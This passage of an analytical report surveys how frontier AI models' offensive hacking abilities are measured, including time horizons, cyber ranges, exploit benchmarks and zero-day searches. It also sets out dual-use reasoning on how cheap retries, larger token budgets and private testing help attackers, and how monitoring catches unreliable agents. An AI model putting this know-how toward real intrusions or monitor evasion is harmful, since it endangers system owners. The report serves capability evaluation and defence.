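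The steps of an attack are not independent. An agent that wrongly concludes that a password is useless may write this in its notes and then rely on them for the rest of the attack. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 reasoned first, it stayed fairly accurate even at its hundredth turn. Asking a model to check its answer doesn't always help, because it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A fair test of self-correction has to count these new errors as well as the errors the model fixes.

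Some steps are also harder than others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on "The Last Ones", the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An average success rate per step would describe such a model poorly, because it handles some steps easily and gets stuck at a particular one. The institute adds that the model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for that step or because it has lost track of its plan, and the stall alone does not show which.

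In a 2025 hacking contest that Mayoral-Vilches helped to run, agents gained initial access to a target in about 13 of 46 cases, retrieved an ordinary user's file in about six, and retrieved the administrator's file in about one. (These counts are calculated from the published confidence intervals.) Multiplying the probabilities of success at each step predicts this steep decline, but agents had only 15 minutes, so some may have failed for lack of time rather than ability.

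### Time horizons

Step counts depend on how testers define a step, and two testers might divide the same attack into 10 steps or 50. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. The model's own working time is not part of the measure, so a model with a one-hour horizon might take four minutes or all night to finish an hour-long task.

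Kwa and colleagues calculate a horizon in four steps:

1. They collect tasks of very different lengths, 170 in the original study, which range from choosing a file in a few seconds to research projects of many hours.
2. They pay skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and record the time each successful person takes. The task's length is the geometric mean of these times, an average that very slow people affect less than they would the ordinary one.
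3. They run each model about eight times on every task and mark each run as a success or a failure.
4. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and read the horizon off the curve.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*₅₀)^β)

where P(success) is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *h*₅₀ is the model's 50% horizon and β is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses *h*₅₀ and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*₅₀, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the chance of success is 1/2, which is why *h*₅₀ is called the 50% horizon.

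The 80% horizon, *h*₈₀, is the value of *t* at which P(success) is 0.8. That happens when (*t*/*h*₅₀)^β equals 1/4, because 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Solving for *t* gives

*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ · 4^(−1/β)

Since β is positive, 4^(−1/β) is less than 1, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so reducing failures means giving them shorter ones. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and half if β is 2. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve to mathematics problems, so the curve is not specific to software or hacking.

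For the models in METR's study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.8 to 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that METR later put these at about 55 and 20 minutes, which would make β about 1.4. A horizon is most trustworthy near the middle of the curve. The 50% figure hardly moved, but the predicted success rate on a four-hour task fell from about 20% to 12%.

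The required success rate can affect when a model crosses a threshold. METR's example framework sets one threshold at solving eight-hour offensive challenges half the time, which is a 50% horizon of eight hours. If it required 80% success on the same challenges, a model would need a 50% horizon of 32 to 48 hours. If horizons double every 4.7 months, models would reach that level 9 to 12 months later.

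### A simpler curve

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation for the same data. If an agent has a constant risk of failing fatally in each minute of a task, as measured in human time, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount. That amount is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon, *h*₅₀. The agent's chance of success on a task of length *t* is therefore 2^(−*t*/*h*₅₀).

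If the risk of failure is constant over a task, a model with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has only a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one, even if it treats it as two eight-hour tasks. Ord's curve, which assumes a constant risk, fits METR's results roughly as well as METR's own and requires estimating one number instead of two. He infers that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Better recovery could explain this, as could the mixture of stronger and weaker people in the sample.

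The two curves agree in the middle and diverge on long tasks.

| Task length | Success rate on METR's curve, if β = 1 | Success rate on Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the 50% horizon | 99% | 99.3% |
| A quarter of it | 80% | 84% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| Four times as long | 20% | 6% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 0.1% |

A defender who wants 99% reliability should give the model only very short tasks, whichever curve they use. The choice of curve matters much more for an attacker who can tolerate many failures. At ten times the horizon, METR's curve implies an average of 11 attempts for each success, and Ord's implies about a thousand. Neither curve is reliable that far out, because METR's tests contain few very long tasks. Kwa and colleagues also say they lack the data to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%.

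Human completion time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

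The measured length of a task also depends on which people the testers time. On a small set of METR's internal software tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. On the longer tasks in METR's study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. An "eight-hour task" is one that takes eight hours for the people who complete it, so a 50% success rate is better than it sounds.

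### The AI Security Institute's cyber tasks

METR's tests include some security puzzles but are mostly about software. The most careful estimates for hacking come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose narrow suite has 96 self-contained tasks covering finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, attacks on websites and cryptography. AISI uses 70 of them to compare models from different years. It rates 18 of these as suitable for a technical person with little security background, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and only eight for experts with more than ten.

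Human experts attempted over a third of the tasks while being timed. For the rest, the AI Security Institute used experts' estimates of how long each task would take, which could be too high or too low. Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute calculated time horizons much as METR does, focusing on the 80% success rate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means that, given 2.5 million tokens per task, it would succeed about 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite. Breaking into a company network differs from the suite because the intruder has to find the tasks as well as solve them.

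The institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons double every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they double every 4.7 months. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would take about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one.

Models reached that point sooner than either estimate implied. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview could solve all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, every time, within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and also solved the sixth after the institute removed the limit. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed of progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model at the time. Part of the earlier acceleration may also have come from the way horizons are measured. If hacking tasks behave like those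 Nguyen and Fithian studied, a horizon of a few minutes can grow quickly without the model improving much.

The newest models solved every task, which made their horizons almost impossible to measure. A model's horizon is estimated by fitting a curve to show where it begins to fail, so a model that never fails could have a horizon of 12 hours, the length of the longest task, or 12 weeks. The institute's estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore have very high upper limits. Six tasks are also a small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of all such long tasks would have a one-in-20 chance of solving six chosen at random. Few human experts had timed themselves on these six tasks.

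The institute keeps the token limit and a simple scaffold because they make models fail. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit is odd for a safety test, since a real attacker has no reason to accept it.

### Lyptus's estimates and the effect of a larger budget

Peters (2025) began an independent series of estimates in June 2025 with *Extending cyber task horizons*, which applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks. The best models then had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. The estimates are noisy because Peters gave each model one attempt at each task.

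In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters recounts how this work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and to a larger study with ten professional security practitioners. The study covered 291 tasks and models released between 2019 (GPT-2) and early 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, capabilities doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens.

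Three hours is much longer than the institute's 16 minutes partly because the two figures use different success rates. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as in METR's study, three hours at 50% corresponds to between 30 and 45 minutes at 80%. The Lyptus models were also about five months newer than Sonnet 4.5, roughly enough time for the horizon to double. The rough agreement between the two results is encouraging because the groups used different tasks and experts.

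Lyptus also found that raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the rate of progress reported in the study, a gain of that size would otherwise have taken about ten months. A company that tests a model on a small budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

Neither series gives a firm horizon for the strongest models of late 2026. Epoch AI's index combines benchmark scores and does not convert them into human time. The AI Security Institute did not use its cyber ranges to calculate horizons in May because it had only two. For the newest models, the main evidence of reliability is how often they finish the same range.

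### When an attacker can simply try again

A low success rate matters much less to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would need 20 attempts on average, and 45 attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, about 230 attempts would give it the same chance.

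A model that often fails can still be useful to an attacker if each attempt costs little. AISI estimated in July 2026 that a full 100-million-token run on one of its ranges cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Constantin reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy was $168. If it had succeeded only one time in ten at that price, the average cost of a success would still have been under $1,700. Many criminals could afford that, and a few failures would not stop them. The espionage group that used Claude got into only a few of its roughly 30 targets, but the campaign was apparently still worthwhile.

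This argument for tolerating failure has limits. Retrying works only if *p* is above zero. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and nothing in its results suggests that another hundred attempts would have helped. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy when an exploit either runs or fails but much harder when an agent reports that it has found something valuable. Many short attempts also cannot always replace a long one. Forty attempts of 2.5 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but if the attack needs more than 2.5 million tokens to finish, all 40 will fail.

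The most important limit is that a failed attempt may alert the target. Suppose that each failure has a probability *q* of doing so, and that an alerted defender shuts the attacker out for good. An attempt can then end in success, with probability *p*, or in a failure that gives the attacker away, with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually getting in is the share of endings that are successes:

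*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

| Success rate of one attempt | No failure alerts the target | 1 in 20 does | Half do | Every failure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 51% | 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 97% | 75% | 60% |

If no one is monitoring, both agents eventually get in, and the more reliable one gets in sooner. If every failure raises the alarm, the attacker gets only one attempt, so success depends entirely on reliability. Monitoring is therefore a strong defence against unreliable agents but a weaker one against reliable agents. If defenders catch half of failures instead of one in 20, the less reliable agent's chance of getting in falls by four-fifths, but the more reliable agent still gets in three times out of four.

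An alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) separates the time an attacker needs to succeed, the time a defender needs to notice, and the time the defender needs to make the system safe again. If a company needs 24 hours to notice an intruder and shut them out, it would be too late to stop an attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, but would have time to stop one that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median. Speed can also make up for some unreliability, because a faster agent can make more attempts in the same period.

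Alerting a target also harms some attackers more than others. A gang that will accept any victim can move on to another business if the first one notices it. A spy who wants one ministry's files has no other target, and a failed attempt may expose a zero-day the spy had been saving, which the software's makers would then fix for everybody. Patience can reduce the risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that an attacker with plenty of time, unlike one in a hurry, can wait for favourable conditions and learn from failures. None of this settles whether AI favours attackers overall. Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for each side of that question in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

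A threshold for what a model "can" do needs to state how many attempts the model gets. A model that builds a working exploit once in 20 tries is already dangerous if the attacker can test each attempt on a private copy of the software, where failures alert nobody. A threshold that required an 80% success rate before safeguards applied would miss that danger. Success on a single attempt is the better measure for a break-in at a closely monitored company, where one mistake may end the attack.

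## Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software

OpenAI's Critical level, Meta's Cyber 2 and Amazon's threshold all depend on whether a model can find vulnerabilities that nobody has found before. A working exploit doesn't settle this by itself. The model may have worked the attack out, or it may have read about it during training, and the exploit looks the same either way. Testers therefore have to know how much of the answer the model started with. They use four kinds of test, which give the model less and less:

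1. In a planted puzzle, someone has built a program around a hidden answer, so the model knows there is something to find.
2. In a test on known flaws, the model learns about a real vulnerability, often along with the fix or an input that triggers it, and has to write the exploit.
3. In a test on recent flaws, the task is the same, but the vulnerability became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.
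4. In a search of real software, the model receives a current program and a goal. It gets no hint, and there may be nothing to find.

### Planted puzzles

Capture-the-flag tasks were long the usual measure of hacking ability, but models quickly became too capable for them. On OpenAI's set, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had retired the set because models scored too high for the test to separate them. Anthropic likewise no longer considers Cybench informative, because Claude Mythos Preview solved every puzzle it tried in all ten attempts.

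Solving a puzzle shows that a model can recognise and apply a known technique. It is weaker evidence that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, where nobody guarantees that a solution exists.

SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering on 262 compiled programs, all derived from 19 that were developed privately so that no model could have seen the answers. A model has to meet six objectives for each program. In four attempts, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the programs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. Astra also used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. Many of the programs are variants of the same code, so the test is less varied than its size suggests. Astra was already close to the maximum score in the first SRE-Bench results OpenAI published.

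### Known flaws

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that earlier tests counted a crash as success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Their test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. An automatic grader then checks for 16 achievements, from running the faulty code to making V8 run code of the attacker's choice. The grader uses fresh random values each time, so a model can't pass by claiming success or reusing a number from an earlier run.

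In May 2026, eight publicly available models each reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, but none took full control in the main test. (GPT-5.5 did so once when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's coding tool.) Mythos Preview, which was not public, took full control using 18 of the flaws. These figures count the best of three attempts.

Less than four months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tested. Astra could have done this without succeeding on every attempt, because OpenAI made five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if any of them took full control. A model that succeeded in only 56% of its attempts would fail all five attempts at a given flaw less than 2% of the time, so it would have an even chance of a perfect score.

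OpenAI also warns that contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data, may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended 2023 flaw, then recalled a 2024 flaw and used it to take control of V8.

Mythos Preview's attack on the same 2023 flaw shows that an old flaw can be exploited in a new way. The public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee, who had once discussed the same approach with someone who wrote a public exploit and dismissed it as too complex. No public source described the technique. OpenAI's Critical level also covers "novel strategies", but on the benchmark this exploit scores the same as one copied from a website.

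ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident, covers ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, but withheld the patch. With two hours per task and standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 in 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. The researchers then switched the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again in 45 and GPT-5.5 in 21. When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

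Mythos Preview also got in through a flaw other than the intended one in 69 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Nobody had told the agents about these flaws, but the software was out of date, so the models may have remembered them rather than discovered them. Wang and colleagues read some of the records and found that agents had usually noticed a more powerful flaw close to the intended one. In a few cases, an agent decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for another. This suggests that at least some were real discoveries, though the totals don't show how many.

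OpenAI tested Astra on a revised set of 869 ExploitGym tasks in which agents stay offline throughout. Astra did better than Sol, especially under tight token limits.

Many exploits can come from very few flaws. Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in a test that started from 50 kinds of crash, but Anthropic found that almost all of them relied on the same two flaws. After Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In total it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview can tell which flaws are worth pursuing, but weaker evidence that it can exploit any flaw it is given. The test also ran without the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack.

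Other tests reward finding a known flaw rather than exploiting it. In CyberGym, the agent reads a general description of a past flaw and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview did this on the first attempt in 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. SEC-Bench Pro covers 183 past flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. A model searching such a large program may trigger the wrong flaw, so the grader has to identify the faulty part of the source code. OpenAI found that the public grader could not do this accurately, which limited how high any model could score. OpenAI added an agent that checks whether repairing the relevant files makes the model's input harmless.

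### Flaws too recent to remember

To test Astra when it couldn't rely on memory, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra took full control much more often than Sol while using far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days in V8 during the test and used them in its attack.

Astra's lead over Sol therefore can't come only from remembering old exploits. The comparison doesn't show how much memory helped with the original 41 flaws, since Sol may have remembered some of those too. Measuring that would require comparing Astra's success rates on old and recent flaws, allowing for any difference in difficulty. The two zero-days are stronger evidence than the score that Astra can find unknown flaws, because it found them without anyone pointing them out.

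Anthropic ran a similar check on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Cheng and colleagues chose 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after 1 January 2026, which was after every tested model's knowledge cutoff. Each model had to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight tries each, for a simulated total of $35 million, and the next best model took about $20 million. The dollar figures depend heavily on how much money a few contracts held, so the number of successes is a better measure of skill. The models had an advantage over the original attackers, because every tested contract was certain to have a flaw.

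### What Mythos Preview found in real software

For thresholds that require zero-days, the closest test is to have a model search current software for flaws without a hint. Carlini and colleagues point out that a flaw nobody knew about can't have been in the training data. They turned to these searches in early 2026 because Mythos Preview had saturated most of Anthropic's benchmarks.

Mythos Preview received a program and its source code on an isolated system, along with a short request to find a vulnerability. To divide the work, a model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then searched the files, starting with the highest rated, and a final agent filtered out false or trivial reports.

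The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a heavily tested program for processing video. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working exploit.

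Without further help, Mythos Preview took several hours to find a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and write an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a file server. The flaw was easier to exploit than it sounds because the protections that would normally stop such an attack did not cover that part of the code.

The Linux kernel was harder to exploit. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen attacks that combined two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a machine. But after several thousand scans, it could not exploit any of the flaws that an attacker could reach over the network, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. Mythos Preview also failed to write a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

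Single runs rarely succeeded. Anthropic ran the model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and recorded the worst failure it could cause. The model took over the program's execution in ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did so in none.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch and Anthropic would not describe them. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let readers confirm later that it had them at the time. It based its estimate that the model had found thousands of serious flaws on 198 reports that human experts checked. The experts' severity ratings were within one level of the model's in 98% of those reports. Outside testers reported that an early version of Mythos Preview failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern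 patches.

### Astra's searches

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench resembles the test that Mythos Preview failed. It has 22 targets of three kinds: runtimes, which execute other programs; parsers, which read files; and proxies, which control what can leave a network. OpenAI modelled them on software it uses. The model gets the source code and has to break in and retrieve a protected string. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets (four of five runtimes, five of 14 parsers and one of three proxies), and Sol succeeded on one. OpenAI says breaking a runtime would not let an attacker out of OpenAI's own systems, because further layers surround the runtime.

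Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a larger set of tests, which the company ran with OpenAI's cooperation. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Each challenge has a goal that testers can verify. Astra solved 86 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw that is still present in a realistic set-up, so Astra did not necessarily find a zero-day in each challenge it solved.

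Astra did find several zero-days. One let an attacker run commands on a widely used database server, including its latest version. Another gave an attacker control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, although Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would have contained the attack. A third let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

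Irregular's other two suites test skills besides finding flaws. On the ten long attacks in CyScenarioBench, Astra had an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once, and Sol completed six. The third suite has 22 short tasks in three areas, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once.

| Type of short task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
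| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra was no better at evasion (avoiding detection), though it had the most room to improve there. It improved at nearly everything else Irregular measured. With so few tasks, a small change in evasion might not show up in the averages. Still, a model can evidently get much better at breaking into systems without improving at evasion.

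### What predicted difficulty measures

Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by how difficult it expects them to be. The results do not follow its predictions closely.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's success rate was nine percentage points higher on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, but this could be chance. Excluding the seven Elite challenges leaves 219. Even if all of these were Medium or Hard and split evenly, a gap that large would appear about one time in six if the two groups were equally difficult. However, the success rate of Sol, a weaker model, hardly changed from Easy to Hard. If the labels measured difficulty for models, Sol should have done noticeably better on the Easy challenges.

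The labels may instead reflect what would be difficult for a person. An expert might call a target hard because it takes weeks of reading unfamiliar code, which a model can do in hours. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious to weaken, because a model can go through tedious steps quickly. A challenge that requires one unusual idea could look easy to an expert who has seen the idea before, but be hard for a model.

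The Elite challenges do seem harder than the Hard ones. If they had been no harder for Astra, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven. But a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, so a company would need many more Elite challenges before it could use a lack of successes as evidence that a model was below a threshold.

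### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. The AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, as time for defenders to prepare. If small open models could already find the same flaws, the restriction would have given defenders very little advantage.

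Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argues that small, inexpensive models can do much of the work. Fort's company, AISLE, finds flaws with a system that can use many different models, so it benefits if the system matters more than the model. Fort took the single function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, added some context and asked eight inexpensive models to assess it. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small open model explained it fully and another came close, but a third judged the code safe.

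A reader then pointed out that one of these models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after it had been fixed. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18. At that rate, a model checking a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, would report the real flaw along with 666 false ones. Ordinary functions would probably cause fewer false alarms than one that closely resembles a known flaw, but even a much lower rate would leave the real flaw among many false reports. Fort accepts this and concludes that the surrounding system has to filter the reports. Fort also says the experiments don't show small models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves.

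In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five public models eight attempts each at finding the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws in a whole file. None of the 40 attempts on OpenBSD described the flaw completely, and only one named the right function as its main finding. On FreeBSD, two of 40 did. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts had revealed how the flaws worked. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that AISLE's follow-up rediscovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw.

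*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) is the most controlled comparison. It tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, giving each model the right file or files and three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. The models usually settled too early on something else in the file that looked suspicious.

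The Claude result may be out of date. David and Gervais call the model Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list contains a date in May 2025 and appears to belong to the much older Claude Opus 4. They also allowed it only 15 minutes and 20 rounds per stage. Like Fort and Semgrep, they had no results for Mythos Preview under the same conditions. Anthropic spread its 1,000 runs on OpenBSD over many files and has not published how often Mythos Preview finds the flaw when given the right file, so that model might also fail in most sets of three short attempts.

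Across these experiments, many models can explain a flaw once someone has pointed to it. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) covers 360 runs by 12 set-ups of open-weight models on ten CyberGym tasks. In almost every run, the model identified the faulty function and the missing check, but in many runs it could not build an input that triggered the flaw. On the tasks that separated stronger set-ups from weaker ones, no model with fewer than 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) succeeded.

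## Attacks on hardened and defended targets

Developers' thresholds describe targets as well as skills. A hardened target has protections that make it difficult to exploit, such as current software, encrypted traffic and separate accounts for administrators. A defended target is monitored by people or software that can detect an attack and respond. A critical system is one whose failure would seriously harm many people or the economy, however well or badly it is protected.

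A target can be any one of these without being the others.

| Typical example | Hardened | Defended | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's up-to-date phone | Yes | No | No |
| A university network with many old machines and a round-the-clock security team | No | Yes | No |
| A small water company's pump controls, running old software | No | No | Yes |
| A large bank's payment system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

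Many real organizations are in the water company's position. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that some owners of industrial control systems cannot install a fix within three days. The only timing they control is how soon they take those systems off the internet.

One of OpenAI's two definitions of its Critical level refers to "hardened real-world critical systems", and the other refers to "hardened targets". Neither mentions a defender, so a model could reach the level without facing a security team. A model that could only break into poorly protected systems, such as pump controls like the water company's, would not meet either definition, although the harm might be greater than from breaking into a well-protected phone.

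### A flaw, a machine and an operation

Finding a flaw does not always let an attacker take over a machine, and taking over one machine may not get them what they came for, as Claude Mythos Preview's results in real software show. The flaw it found in FFmpeg will probably never lead to a break-in. Its FreeBSD exploit gives full control of a file server, but an intruder who wants payroll records still has to find out which machine holds them and how to reach it.

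An attacker can also skip some of these achievements. Someone with a stolen password, for example, may complete an operation without finding a flaw or writing an exploit. A model that has found hundreds of flaws may still fail on the second machine it enters. A whole operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well at single tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors.

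Testers also have to decide where an operation ends. On a cyber range, it usually ends when the agent controls the network. A criminal gang would still have to steal or encrypt something and collect a ransom, and a spy might need to stay unnoticed for months.

### A company network and an industrial plant

AISI built its first two cyber ranges to test whether models could put the steps of an attack together. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

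*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run by any of the seven reached 22 steps.

AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for the 22 steps completed in that run and 14 hours for the whole attack. That is an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten, so counting steps overstates how close a model that stalls two-thirds of the way through is to finishing.

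The comparison also shows how performance depends on computing. The number of steps rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the tokens spent, which can be written as

*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*

where *S* is the average number of steps completed, *T* is the number of tokens, *a* is a constant that sets the model's starting level, and *b* is the number of steps it gains each time the budget grows tenfold. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The person running the attack needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only money.

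Each further step takes more tokens than the last, however. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so its *b* is about 6. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 400 times the 100 million tokens to average all 32 steps, which would cost about $34,000 per run at AISI's July prices. The trend may not continue, because a model can get stuck on a step that it can't pass with any number of tokens.

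A better model can make the same progress with fewer tokens. According to the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens in April 2026, an average that includes the three runs in which it finished the whole attack. By the same formula, Opus 4.6 would have needed about ten times as many tokens to match it.

By then AISI had raised its estimate of how long the attack would take a human expert from 14 hours to 20. That revision is a reason not to treat a completed range as a precise time horizon.

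Progress on the industrial range came later. The newest models in the seven-model comparison averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third step. Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so the failure was little evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

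In May the AI Security Institute reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, had also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

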